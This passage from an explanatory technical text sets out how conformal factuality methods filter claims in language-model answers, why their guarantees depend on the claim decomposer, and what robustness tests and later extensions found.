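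The guarantee also applies to the extracted claims and their labels rather than directly to the prose. Mohri and Hashimoto assume that the merged text is true exactly when all of its claims are true, which fails if merging adds a false connection between two true claims. They also count subjective statements as acceptable. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which applies the method to questions that require several documents, counts only supported claims as factual. A 90% guarantee therefore means something different in the two studies.

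The decomposer has to stay the same because the thresholds in step 2 come from its claims. Suppose every answer about a chemist gives the year of an award, the year is right only 60% of the time, and everything else is true. A fine decomposer puts the year in its own claim, and the model gives that claim 0.5 and all others 0.9. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the method sets the threshold just above 0.5, which removes the years and leaves only true claims. A coarser decomposer puts the year and the award in one claim, which the model rates at 0.9. With the old threshold this claim survives, and only 60% of answers are free of errors instead of the 90% that the method guarantees. Refitting the threshold restores the guarantee, but 40% of the answers now have a false claim at 0.9, so the new threshold has to be above 0.9, which removes every claim.

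Mohri and Hashimoto also offer a weaker guarantee that at least a certain fraction of the remaining claims is true. This guarantee depends even more on how the answer is split. An answer with eight true claims and two false ones fails a 90% requirement but meets it if the decomposer adds ten trivial true claims. Mohri and Hashimoto point out that there is no agreed way to separate claims and that such a fraction has no meaning without one.

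In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when thresholds are fitted on examples that don't match the new answers. They fitted thresholds either on Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 claims or on claims from the open model they were testing. With the GPT-4 claims, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially for strict targets and on mathematics. They list a change of decomposer as one possible cause of such a mismatch but didn't test it separately. GPT-4 had split the older answers and GPT-5-nano split the new ones, so the experiment apparently changed the answering model, the decomposer and the source of the labels together.

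In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. The guarantee failed when the examples contained too few of these false claims. Including enough of them restored the guarantee but left many more answers with no claims. The researchers therefore recommend reporting how many answers keep at least one claim, and how often those answers are free of errors.

Other work extends the original method in different ways. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Cherian and colleagues adapted it in 2024 so that the guarantee also holds within groups of questions, such as those on one topic. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends it to reasoning, where a step may make no sense if the filter has removed an earlier one. *IntroConformal* (2026) applies it to models that describe images and documents, and measures how often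 stricter targets cause the model to give no answer. All of these methods still fit their thresholds to claims from a particular decomposer, so changing the prompt or model that splits the text requires labeling new examples and refitting the threshold.
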